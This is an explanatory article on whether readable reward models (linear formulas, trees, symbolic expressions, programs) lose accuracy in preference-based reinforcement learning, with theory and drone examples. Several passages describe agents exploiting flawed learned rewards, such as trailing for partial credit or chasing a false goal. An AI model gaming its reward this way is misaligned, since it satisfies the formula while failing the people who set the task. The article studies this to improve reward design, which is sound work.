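# Whether interpretable reward models must sacrifice accuracy in reinforcement learning

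## What are interpretable reward models, and how is their accuracy measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (for an aircraft, its position, speed and attitude), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The agent's return is a weighted sum of its rewards over a run, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the goal of training as finding a policy with the highest expected return.

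The reward determines what the agent will try to do. A programmer can write down the reward for a board game, but nobody can for most practical tasks, so researchers fit a reward model to human judgements. This model is a learned function that gives a number to a state, a transition or a response, and researchers use that number as the reward when they train a policy. The model is usually a deep neural network, which nobody can read. An interpretable reward model has a form that a person can read directly, such as a short formula or a small tree of yes/no tests. Many researchers assume that this readability reduces accuracy, but others disagree.

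### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough hand-written version tends to produce an agent that satisfies the formula but not the person. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm instead observes an expert and infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. But people cannot demonstrate everything, such as how to move a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Demonstrations also don't identify a single reward, since many different rewards explain the same behaviour, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

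Comparisons require less effort from people. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Each answer took three to five seconds, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the current reward model and generated new clips to compare, and the reward model trained on the new answers.

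To turn answers into rewards they used a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the sums of the model's rewards over two clips. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1}+e^{G_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}.$$

Only the difference between the two sums matters, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss over all comparisons,

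$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\big],$$

where $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the person chose the first clip, the reverse if they chose the second, and each is one half for a tie.

Suppose an operator wants a drone to follow another aircraft closely while staying above 50 m. Each step earns minus a tenth of the distance in metres, with a further penalty of 5 if the drone is below 50 m. (This is a simplified version of Chase, a task in *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) that also has terms for line of sight and roll.) In the first clip, the drone stays high enough at distances of 20, 15 and 10 m, for a total reward of −4.5. In the second, it stays high enough at 12, 10 and 8 m, for a total of −3.0. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, about 82%, that the operator prefers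 the second clip. If the operator chooses the second clip, the loss grows by 0.20; if the operator chooses the first, it grows by 1.70. If the drone in the second clip had dropped below 50 m for a single step, that clip's total would have been −8.0 and the predicted probability of choosing the first clip would have been 97%.

People make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This means no predicted probability can exceed 95%. They also rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The absolute level of a learned reward carries no information, because adding a constant to every step doesn't change predictions between clips of equal length.

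### Four readable forms and a neural baseline

The loss can use sums from any function that gives a number to each step, so the reward model can take a readable form instead of being a neural network.

A sparse linear formula multiplies a few features of the state by weights and adds the results. With $d$ for distance and a yes/no feature $b$ that equals 1 below 50 m, the toy reward is

$$r = -0.1\,d - 5\,b.$$

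Sparse means that few weights are nonzero. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, connects sparsity to human memory, which can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The formula above is exact only because somebody supplied $b$ in advance, because a single weight on raw altitude could not express the threshold.

A decision tree splits the states by a series of tests and attaches one reward value to each final branch, or leaf. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, grow such reward trees from preferences. For the drone, a tree with three leaves might be:

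```
altitude below 50 m?
    yes:  reward -8
    no:   distance below 20 m?
              yes:  reward -1
              no:   reward -4
```

The three values are averages of the toy reward, assuming distance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 60 m. The tree has the correct altitude threshold but treats distances of 21 m and 59 m as the same.

A symbolic reward is a short expression of arithmetic and logical operators, and a search procedure picks the operators as well as the numbers. Here it might find

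$$r = -\big(0.1\,d + \text{if}(h < 50,\ 5,\ 0)\big),$$

with $h$ for altitude. This equals the linear formula in value, but the search had to discover the threshold, which the linear model received ready-made. Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, store their expressions as small "symbolic trees". These are a different thing from decision trees, since their nodes are operations such as addition and every input passes through all of them.

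A reward program is executable code:

```
def reward(state):
    penalty = 0.1 * state.distance
    if state.altitude < 50:
        penalty += 5
    return -penalty
```

Reward programs can name intermediate quantities, loop over objects and reuse functions. Some methods search for a program that fits examples, demonstrations or preferences. In others, a language model writes the program. Eureka, a 2023 system, generates reward code from a task description and revises it based on how the trained agent performs. But code is not always readable. According to *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), Eureka's rewards are useful but lack interpretability and compositional structure.

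The neural baseline is a neural-network reward model fit to the same data as the readable one. Even a tiny network for the drone, with distance and altitude as inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, has 4,417 adjustable numbers, compared with five for the tree above (two thresholds and three rewards). The network can fit almost any pattern in the answers, but the operator can't interpret any of its numbers individually.

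### Readable by design or explained afterwards

Another way to make sense of a neural reward model is to keep it and fit an explanation to it later. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the network. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

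In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell examined learned rewards using saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output, and counterfactual inputs, which change one thing to see how it affects the reward. Both methods revealed features the reward depended on, some of them surprising. But they were poor at predicting whether the reward would still work in a new environment, because they highlighted many differences that did not matter for the resulting policy.

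A reward model's form alone does not show which of the two approaches it uses. Reviews such as the one in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) list trees learned directly as rewards, but also a tree that only imitates a neural reward. With the imitation, the agent still trains on the network. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) falls somewhere in between. It converts a learned reward into a simpler, equivalent one and then plots the result.

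The distinction matters for accuracy because readability can make the agent worse only when the readable model itself supplies the reward. An explanation fitted afterwards does not change the policy's performance, though it loses faithfulness to the model it explains.

### Synthetic preferences

Researchers can't tell whether an agent got worse without knowing what it should have done, and nobody has access to the reward function in a real person's head. They therefore commonly choose a ground-truth reward, hide it from the learner and use it to label comparisons between trajectories. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) does this with CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. The hidden reward is 1 for every step on which the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole is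 within 12 degrees of upright, and 0 otherwise. An automatic labeller prefers whichever trajectory has the higher total. Kalra and Brown fit a reward tree and a neural baseline to those labels, train a policy on each, and score both policies with the hidden reward.

Simulating the teacher is fast and cheap and gives an exact score, but it makes the teacher far more reliable than a person. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses simulated teachers with human failings. Some choose nearly at random when two clips are close in quality. Others give more weight to the end of a clip, flip 10% of their answers by mistake, refuse to compare two bad clips or declare ties. The two leading algorithms tested often did badly with teachers who gave wrong answers. On a hard four-legged walking task, teachers who could skip a comparison or declare a tie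 were more useful than the perfect teacher, who had to pick a winner every time.

A ground-truth reward is usually short because someone wrote it by hand. CartPole's is two range checks, and the rewards in the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues are simple functions of distances, positions and velocities. A small tree or formula therefore has a fair chance of recovering such a reward. Independent evidence seems scarcer for the harder case, in which the preferences come from people whose wishes may not fit a short formula.

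### Three yardsticks

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (pairs not used in training) for which the model ranks the preferred item higher. Guessing scores 50%. If people answer at random one time in ten, even the true reward will score at most about 95%. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so in the drone example the 82% and 97% predictions each count as one correct answer. It also applies only to the kind of pairs in the test set. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) stress in *STARC* that a policy which optimises a learned reward moves into states that the test set may hardly cover, where the reward may be wrong.

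Policy return is the total ground-truth reward that a policy collects after training on the learned reward. The shortfall from the best policy is its regret:

$$\text{regret} = G(\text{best policy}) - G(\text{policy trained on the learned reward}),$$

with both returns counted in ground-truth reward. In practice nobody knows the best policy, so researchers substitute an agent that trained on the ground-truth reward directly. Lee and colleagues divide one return by the other. That ratio misleads when returns are negative, as they always are for the drone, and Bewley and colleagues use a measure that avoids the problem. Their oracle regret ratio is the regret divided by the gap between the directly trained agent and a random policy. If direct training reaches −60, random flying −260 and the agent with the learned reward −80, the ratio is 20/200, or 0.10. Zero means no loss and 1 means no better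 than random. The ratio can fall below zero, since the directly trained agent is not necessarily optimal.

Users care about return, but it is an imprecise measure of the reward model itself. Gleave and colleagues point out that a correct reward can yield a bad policy if the training algorithm fails, and that a wrong reward can yield a good policy if the error happens not to matter in that environment. For example, if the user ranks three states A, B, C and the model has learned A, C, B, the agent still goes to A, and the mistake appears only when A is out of reach.

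The third measure is the correlation between the learned reward and the true reward over a common set of transitions. Shifting or rescaling a reward doesn't affect the correlation, as it shouldn't, but reward shaping does. Shaping adds intermediate reward to make a task faster to learn. If $\Phi$ is any function of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ leaves the best policies unchanged. For the drone, setting $\Phi$ to minus the distance adds a bonus for getting closer. Two rewards can therefore correlate poorly even when the same policies are best under both.

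Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to remove this difference. It converts each reward into a standard form that is identical for all rewards that differ only by shaping, then computes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms. The result runs from 0, for equivalent rewards, to 1; a correlation of 0.9 gives about 0.22. Gleave and colleagues also proved that the regret of an optimal policy is at most a constant times this distance. With a discount of 0.99, the constant is at least 1,600 times the typical size of the reward, so the bound is useful only for very small distances.

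EPIC distance depends on which transitions are used in the comparison. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward in a maze except for a tempting false goal in a remote spot. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random wandering and 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.19 for one trained on the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), add that the standard form of EPIC requires evaluating the model on transitions far from its training data, where a learned reward is unreliable. Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, later showed that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret when regret covers all policies, not just optimal ones. Many experiments with readable rewards report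 a simpler measure, correlation on a fixed dataset. Bewley and colleagues report one correlation for single rewards and another for the ranking of whole trajectories.

An interpretable reward model could be less accurate than a neural baseline trained on the same data in two ways. Its fit could be worse, meaning that it ranks fewer held-out pairs correctly or tracks the ground-truth reward less closely. The behaviour it produces could also be worse, meaning that a policy trained on it collects less ground-truth return. A model can do worse on one of these measures without doing worse on the other.

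## Why might interpretability cost no accuracy?

The belief that readable models predict worse predates deep learning. In a 2001 paper, the statistician Leo Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, writing that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" (quoted in Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). He co-wrote CART, a 1984 algorithm that grows a decision tree one split at a time, and gave such trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He also invented the random forest, which predicts better by combining many trees, but a person can't read all those trees together.

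Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, disagreed with Breiman in a published comment. All his models with 27 to 36 input characteristics did equally well on test data, and his readable scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Much of the later dispute is about how common Hoadley's result is.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

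Rudin's article criticising after-the-fact explanations also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The claim covers structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and debt. On such data, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well after careful data preparation. Rudin also criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units.

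One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A machine-learned list of three rules predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so we can't infer from this comparison alone how accurate a neural network would be. Rudin therefore also relies on other studies of reoffending, in which standard machine learning tools and interpretable ones were about equally accurate.

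Credit data provide a more direct test. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for seven kinds of model on the competition's data. An eight-layer neural network classified 72.2% of test cases correctly, plain logistic regression 73.1% and a readable additive model 73.8%. Scores varied by about two points between test folds, so these differences mean little. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

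Rudin took part in much of this work, and other comparisons do find a loss in accuracy. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Johansson and colleagues tested readable models and ensembles on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, and random forests beat the main readable model by a small margin, averaging a little under 5% in accuracy.

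The algorithm that searches for the readable model also matters. Rudin argues that Breiman mistook a weakness of CART for a weakness of trees. CART chooses each split by a rule of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Newer algorithms minimise

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves},$$

so that with $\lambda = 0.01$ an extra leaf has to remove at least one percentage point of error. The seven-leaf tree for the FICO data took 8.1 seconds to find this way. CART rarely finds a tree that comes close to the best, even after many attempts on different subsets of the data. An experiment that compares a CART-style tree with a modern network therefore measures the search algorithm as well as the form of the model.

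### Rashomon sets

Breiman also supplied the main argument against his own dilemma. He noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of one crime. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, $\hat L(f)$ the loss of model $f$ on the training data and $\hat f$ the model with the lowest loss. For a small tolerance $\theta$, the Rashomon set is

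$$\hat R(\mathcal F, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \}.$$

If $\theta$ is 0.01 and the loss is the error rate, the Rashomon set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class in this set.

The argument is that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, illustrate this with a class of 100,000 models, of which 1% are good, and a "simple" class drawn from it at random. The chance that a simple class of 526 models contains no good ones is about $0.99^{526}$, or 0.5%. After allowing for an unlucky training sample, they guarantee with 99% probability that the best of the 526 comes close to the best of the 100,000. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the simple class needs 5,156 models for the same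 guarantee.

Of course, nobody picks a simple class at random. A second version of the argument, which Rudin and colleagues explain, replaces chance with geometry:

1. Assume that every complex model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$ of it, where distance measures how much two models differ as functions.
2. Fit as many balls of radius $\delta$ as possible inside the Rashomon set, with their centres at least $2\delta$ apart.
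3. The centre of each ball is a complex model, so by the first step there is a simple model in the same ball.
4. The whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set, so that simple model is good. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as there are balls.

The argument depends on its first step, which Rudin and colleagues consider reasonable for trees because shallow trees approximate deeper ones well. That step can fail for other forms of model. In the drone example, a weighted sum of raw distance and raw altitude can't closely approximate a reward that drops sharply at 50 m, no matter how many good neural networks exist.

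Semenova and colleagues also found that, on all 52 public datasets they tried, the best model's training loss fell at first as they allowed deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials. Then the loss levelled off, and the Rashomon ratio shrank instead.

### Noisy labels

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that one reason Rashomon sets are often large is that many labels are partly random. For example, whether somebody commits a crime within two years depends on events that no dataset records.

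Suppose each label flips with probability $\rho$. A model that is wrong on 10% of the clean data is wrong on 26% of the data when $\rho$ is 0.2. The variance of its errors rises from $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ to $0.26 \times 0.74 \approx 0.19$. Higher variance makes training results a worse guide to new data. For a finite class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every good model satisfies

$$L(f) - \hat L(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}},$$

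where $L(f)$ is the loss on new data, $n$ the number of training examples, $|R|$ the number of good models and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance among them. (Here $\delta$ is a small probability, not a distance.) In the example, the rise in variance alone makes the second term 46% larger.

An analyst who sees this gap during validation will choose a simpler model class. As Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees. Simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios, because each extra level of a tree creates many more bad trees than good ones. The team proved this for fully grown trees under some assumptions and observed it on 19 datasets. They also flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, and the number of good trees of depth four rose on average.

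They acknowledge that the link between noise and large sets is supported mostly by experiments. Their classification results also use a loss that counts errors, treating all mistakes alike. The cross-entropy loss for preferences punishes confident mistakes more, so the results don't directly cover it. The argument also concerns what can be learned from a limited sample. The bound shrinks as $n$ grows, so with enough examples the noise averages out and a complex pattern becomes learnable.

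### When a smaller class must do worse

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They simply assume that somebody has marked some of the models in a class $\mathcal H$ as interpretable, and call this subset $\mathcal H_I$. A learned model's error then has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and estimation error is how far the learned model falls short of that best one because the data are limited. The cost of insisting on interpretability is

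$$\underbrace{\big[R^*(\mathcal H_I) - R^*(\mathcal H)\big]}_{\text{rise in approximation error}} - \underbrace{\big[E(\mathcal H) - E(\mathcal H_I)\big]}_{\text{fall in estimation error}},$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest error rate in a class and $E$ its estimation error. The first bracket is never negative, because the best model in a subset can't beat the best model in the whole. The second is often positive, because a small class offers fewer ways to overfit.

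Suppose the best possible neural network misranks 4% of clip pairs and the best small tree misranks 7%. Trained on 300 comparisons, the network might misrank 10% and the tree 8%. With 100,000 comparisons, both would come close to their best, and the network would be more accurate by about three points. With plentiful data, the gap would disappear only if some small tree were as accurate as the best network. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states this condition in terms of the Rashomon set, the set of accurate models: a trade-off arises when that set contains no interpretable model.

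Dziugaite and colleagues note that the small class may lose its advantage if the large class can fit the problem almost perfectly, because the large class's estimation error can then shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. They also note that requiring readable rules can make the search harder. Their example is rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can learn such rules if it has to output them in that form. A fast algorithm can learn them if it is allowed to write each rule as one long list of three-way conditions, which is equally accurate but much harder to read.

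### Images and language

Rudin accepts that the case for simple models is much weaker on images. Her 2025 essay distinguishes noisy problems from those in which the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. Neural networks dominate the second kind, which includes vision and language. According to theory from Rudin and colleagues, the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function generates the labels without noise. The distance between classes matters too. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have almost no noise, yet nearly any method does well on them because the classes are far apart.

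Images also lack meaningful features. No single pixel means anything, so a person can't learn anything from a sparse formula over pixels. Rudin points to networks with a final layer that compares parts of an image with learned examples, such as the head of a typical blue jay. These were about as accurate as the networks they came from, but their earlier layers were still those of a deep network.

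The company Guide Labs tried something similar with language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The researchers inserted a module between the main network and its output layer, so that each output score is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. They labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. They trained versions with and without the module across a thousandfold range of computing power, and report that the module caused a small performance penalty that stayed fixed with scale. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times more computing power.

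These are the developer's own figures. The comparison with other models mixes any accuracy lost to the concept module with the effect of less training, so the experiments with and without the module are better evidence. The module makes up only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. A person can see which concepts contributed to an output, but can't read the transformer that decided how strongly each concept applied. The results are therefore weaker evidence that a reward consisting entirely of a formula or a small tree would keep its accuracy.

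### Which premises hold for rewards?

Predicting which of two clips a person will prefer is binary classification, so the arguments above apply fairly directly to preference accuracy.

A small class of models, such as interpretable reward models, has its best chance of matching the accuracy of a larger class when training examples are few and noisy. People make mistakes when they compare clips, and the human time in Christiano and colleagues' experiments would be enough for only about 360 to 6,000 comparisons. Many control tasks also come with named features, such as altitude, speed and distance, which resemble the columns in Rudin's tables.

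Noisy labels can make two reward models look equally accurate when they are not. If each answer flips with probability $\rho$, the gap between the models' preference accuracy is multiplied by $1-2\rho$, so with 10% flips a true gap of five points looks like four. Researchers measure policy return in ground-truth reward, so these flips do not affect how it is scored. Two reward models that seem equally good at predicting answers may therefore train policies of different quality.

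The noise argument doesn't apply when a program labels the clips without error, as in many experiments. If a readable reward does well there, a more likely reason is that the hidden reward is also short, so the readable class can approximate it with almost no error.

The case that interpretable reward models lose no accuracy is weaker when the inputs are pixels. Noise in people's answers does not create named features, and without such features it seems doubtful that every good network has a simple model of similar accuracy. Experiments on image tasks are needed to measure how much accuracy is lost.

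Dziugaite and colleagues assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, and the bounds on Rashomon sets depend on the same assumption. A reinforcement learning agent breaks this assumption because it searches for states with high learned reward, including states that no comparison covered. Models in the same Rashomon set have nearly the same loss on the training data, but their predictions can differ even there, and the definition doesn't limit how much they differ on other data. The Mirage reward of Gleave and colleagues, which had a false goal in a remote spot, failed in this way.

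Neural rewards have this problem too, and none of these theorems shows which kind of model does better outside the data. But some errors are easier to find in a readable model. An operator can see from the drone's three-leaf tree that no state earns more than −1, which rules out an unexpectedly high reward for the agent to find, whereas a network can't be checked this way.

### Many rewards with the same best policy

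Unlike a classifier, which has to give the right label, a reward only has to make the right behaviour optimal, and many different rewards do that. If one of them is simple, a readable model could lead to the same policy as a complicated true reward without matching its values.

Ng, Harada and Russell identified a large family of such rewards in 1999: all those that differ only by shaping. The shaping term for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is $F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is known as the potential. Over a run that never ends, these terms add up to

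$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. A plain bonus for approaching the target would let the drone earn reward by backing away and returning repeatedly. With a potential, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, no policy can raise its return by looping.

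Suppose a pilot's true reward is the drone formula, $-0.1d - 5b$, plus a shaping term whose potential depends on wind, terrain and a dozen other quantities. The full reward is hard to read, but the two-term formula has the same optimal policies. Jenner and Gleave use this equivalence when they search for a simpler version of a learned reward.

The theorem has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) states formally. If an added term does not have this form, there is some environment in which every policy that is optimal with the term is suboptimal without it. Many other changes are harmless in a particular environment, but a simple reward that relies on one may fail when the environment changes.

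The theorem doesn't guarantee that a simple reward exists in the family. The potential must also be bounded if runs never end, and it must be zero in states where a run ends, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A nonzero potential there could add a hidden bonus for a crash that ends the drone's flight. The theorem covers only which policies are optimal, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

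Learning from preferences restricts this freedom further. A tree or formula that takes only the current state as input can express few shaping terms, because they also depend on the next state. More importantly, rewards with the same optimal policies can give different predictions of the operator's preferences. In the first drone clip the distance fell from 20 m to 10 m, and in the second from 12 m to 8 m. The original reward totals were −4.5 and −3.0, which gave an 82% chance that the operator prefers the second clip. If the potential is minus half the distance and we ignore the discount over these few steps, shaping adds 5 to the first total and 2 to the second, making them 0.5 and −1.0. The best policy is the same, but the model now gives an 82% chance that the operator prefers the first clip.

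Training on short clips will therefore reject many rewards that would have produced the right behaviour, including some that may be simpler. Training on comparisons of complete runs rejects fewer of them. If two runs start in the same state and both reach an end state with a potential of zero, shaping adds the same amount to both totals, apart from the effect of discounting, so the predicted preference doesn't change.

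## What can linear, tree and symbolic rewards not represent?

More comparisons can reduce an interpretable reward's estimation error but not its approximation error. For linear formulas and trees, we can derive the minimum approximation error in a few lines of algebra, and the two forms poorly approximate nearly opposite kinds of reward.

### Linear formulas and joint conditions

Suppose the operator wants the drone to stay close to the other aircraft and keep it in view at the same time. Let $a$ be 1 when the drone is close and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 when the aircraft is in view and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 on every step where both conditions hold and 0 on all others. A linear formula over these features has the form $f(a,b) = w_0 + w_1 a + w_2 b$, and its four possible values satisfy

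$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0,$$

because every weight cancels. Statisticians call the left-hand side the interaction term. For the true reward it equals $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. The formula's four errors, combined with the same signs, therefore have to make up a difference of 1. Four numbers can do that only if at least one of them has a size of 0.25 or more.

The formula $-0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b$ reaches this limit. It gives 0.75 when both conditions hold, 0.25 when one holds and −0.25 when neither does, so it is wrong by 0.25 in all four cases.

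The agent can exploit this error by collecting partial credit. Adding 0.25 to every step's reward doesn't change how policies rank when runs have equal length, so we can treat the formula as giving 1 when both conditions hold, 0.5 when one does and 0 when neither does. Suppose the other aircraft turns so often that the drone can meet both conditions on only 40 of 100 steps and meets neither on the other 60, while it repositions. This policy earns 40 under both the true reward and the formula. If the drone instead trails far behind with the aircraft always in view, it earns nothing under the true reward but 50 under the formula, so an agent trained on the formula learns to trail.

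Other weights don't help. If $w_1 + w_2$ is positive, the larger weight is at least half the sum, so meeting only the condition with that weight on every step earns more reward than meeting both conditions on fewer than half the steps. If the sum is zero or negative, meeting both conditions earns no more reward than meeting neither.

Preference accuracy suffers as well. The operator prefers the 40-step run to a run that is always in view but never close, to one that is always close but never in view, and to one that is neither. A linear formula would have to satisfy

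$$0.4(w_1+w_2) > w_2, \qquad 0.4(w_1+w_2) > w_1, \qquad 0.4(w_1+w_2) > 0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $0.8(w_1+w_2) > w_1+w_2$, which holds only if $w_1+w_2$ is negative. The third inequality rules that out, so a linear formula ranks at most two of these three pairs correctly, even with perfect answers.

In an easier environment, where the drone can meet both conditions on every step, the formula and the true reward would have the same best policy, although their values would still differ by 0.25.

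Adding a third feature, $c = ab$, makes the linear formula exact, since $r = c$. But somebody has to know which product to add. With 20 yes/no features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a formula with hundreds of these terms is no longer easy to read. A reward tree represents the reward exactly with three leaves and no extra feature, by testing $a$ and then, if $a$ holds, testing $b$.

### Trees and gradual change

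Trees have trouble with a reward that changes a little with each of many features. Take $d$ features, each running from 0 to 1, and let the true reward be their sum, $x_1 + \dots + x_d$. A linear formula with all weights equal to 1 is exact. For a tree with $L$ leaves, the error has a lower bound:

1. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, so the leaves divide the unit cube into $L$ boxes. The cube has volume 1, so at least one box has a volume of $1/L$ or more.
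2. Let $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_d$ be the side lengths of that box. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means says that the average of positive numbers is at least the $d$-th root of their product. The sides multiply to at least $1/L$, so they sum to at least $d\,L^{-1/d}$.
3. The true reward rises by that sum between the lowest and highest corners of the box, but the tree gives one value to the whole box. At one of the two corners it must be wrong by at least half the rise, $\tfrac{1}{2} d\,L^{-1/d}$.
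4. Over the whole cube the true reward runs from 0 to $d$. Divided by this range, the error is at least $\dfrac{1}{2L^{1/d}}$.

By the same reasoning applied to squared errors, the correlation between the tree and the true reward is at most $\sqrt{1 - L^{-2/d}}$ if states are spread evenly over the cube.

| Features | Smallest possible worst-case error, 16 leaves | Highest possible correlation, 16 leaves | Leaves needed for a 5% error |
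|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 10 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.968 | 100 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.866 | 10,000 |

With four features, a tree that splits each feature once at 0.5 has 16 leaves and an error of 25%, the lowest any 16-leaf tree can reach. A tree with 10,000 leaves would reduce the error to 5%, but it would be too large for anyone to read. This bound is consistent with an aircraft result from Bewley and colleagues, whose trees fell furthest behind neural networks on the one task with a linear true reward, though they say the pattern needs further experiments.

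The bound is weaker when some features matter more than others, because the tree can use more of its leaves on the important ones. With two features and the reward $9x_1 + x_2$, the minimum error for 16 leaves falls from 12.5% of the range to 7.5%. The bound also applies only when the tree must split on the separate features. If their sum is supplied as a feature, the problem has one dimension and 16 leaves are plenty.

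A reward tree gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf, so the agent's actions don't change its reward until it leaves that region. The drone's three-leaf tree gives −1 at every distance below 20 m. Under the toy reward, a drone that stays 19 m from the aircraft receives −1.9 per step and one alongside it receives 0, but the tree gives both −1. Outside 20 m the tree gives −4 at every distance, so a drone approaching from 59 m gets no increase in reward until it crosses the 20 m line. This can slow learning even if the best policy under the tree is reasonable.

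When a reward jumps suddenly, a tree can be more accurate than a neural network. If the reward is 0 below an altitude of 50 m and 1 above it, a tree with two leaves represents it exactly. A continuous function takes almost the same value at 49.99 m and 50.01 m, but the true reward differs by 1, so close to the threshold the function must be wrong by about half the jump or more. Standard neural networks are continuous functions, so this limit applies to the neural baseline too.

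But the tree's limit is the more serious of the two. A network can make its slope steeper until the error is confined to a band a few centimetres wide, which brings its average error close to zero. The tree's error on a gradual reward covers most of the state space, and only adding leaves reduces it. The network's remaining error could still matter if a drone's best position is just above 50 m, because the drone will fly there.

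### Formulas and programs

A symbolic reward or a reward program can combine a weighted sum with a threshold, so it can represent both kinds of reward exactly. The drone's program does this with its `if` statement. A form that allows arithmetic, comparisons and loops can express almost any reward that a person can write down. Its limits come from the list of operators, the search and the variables.

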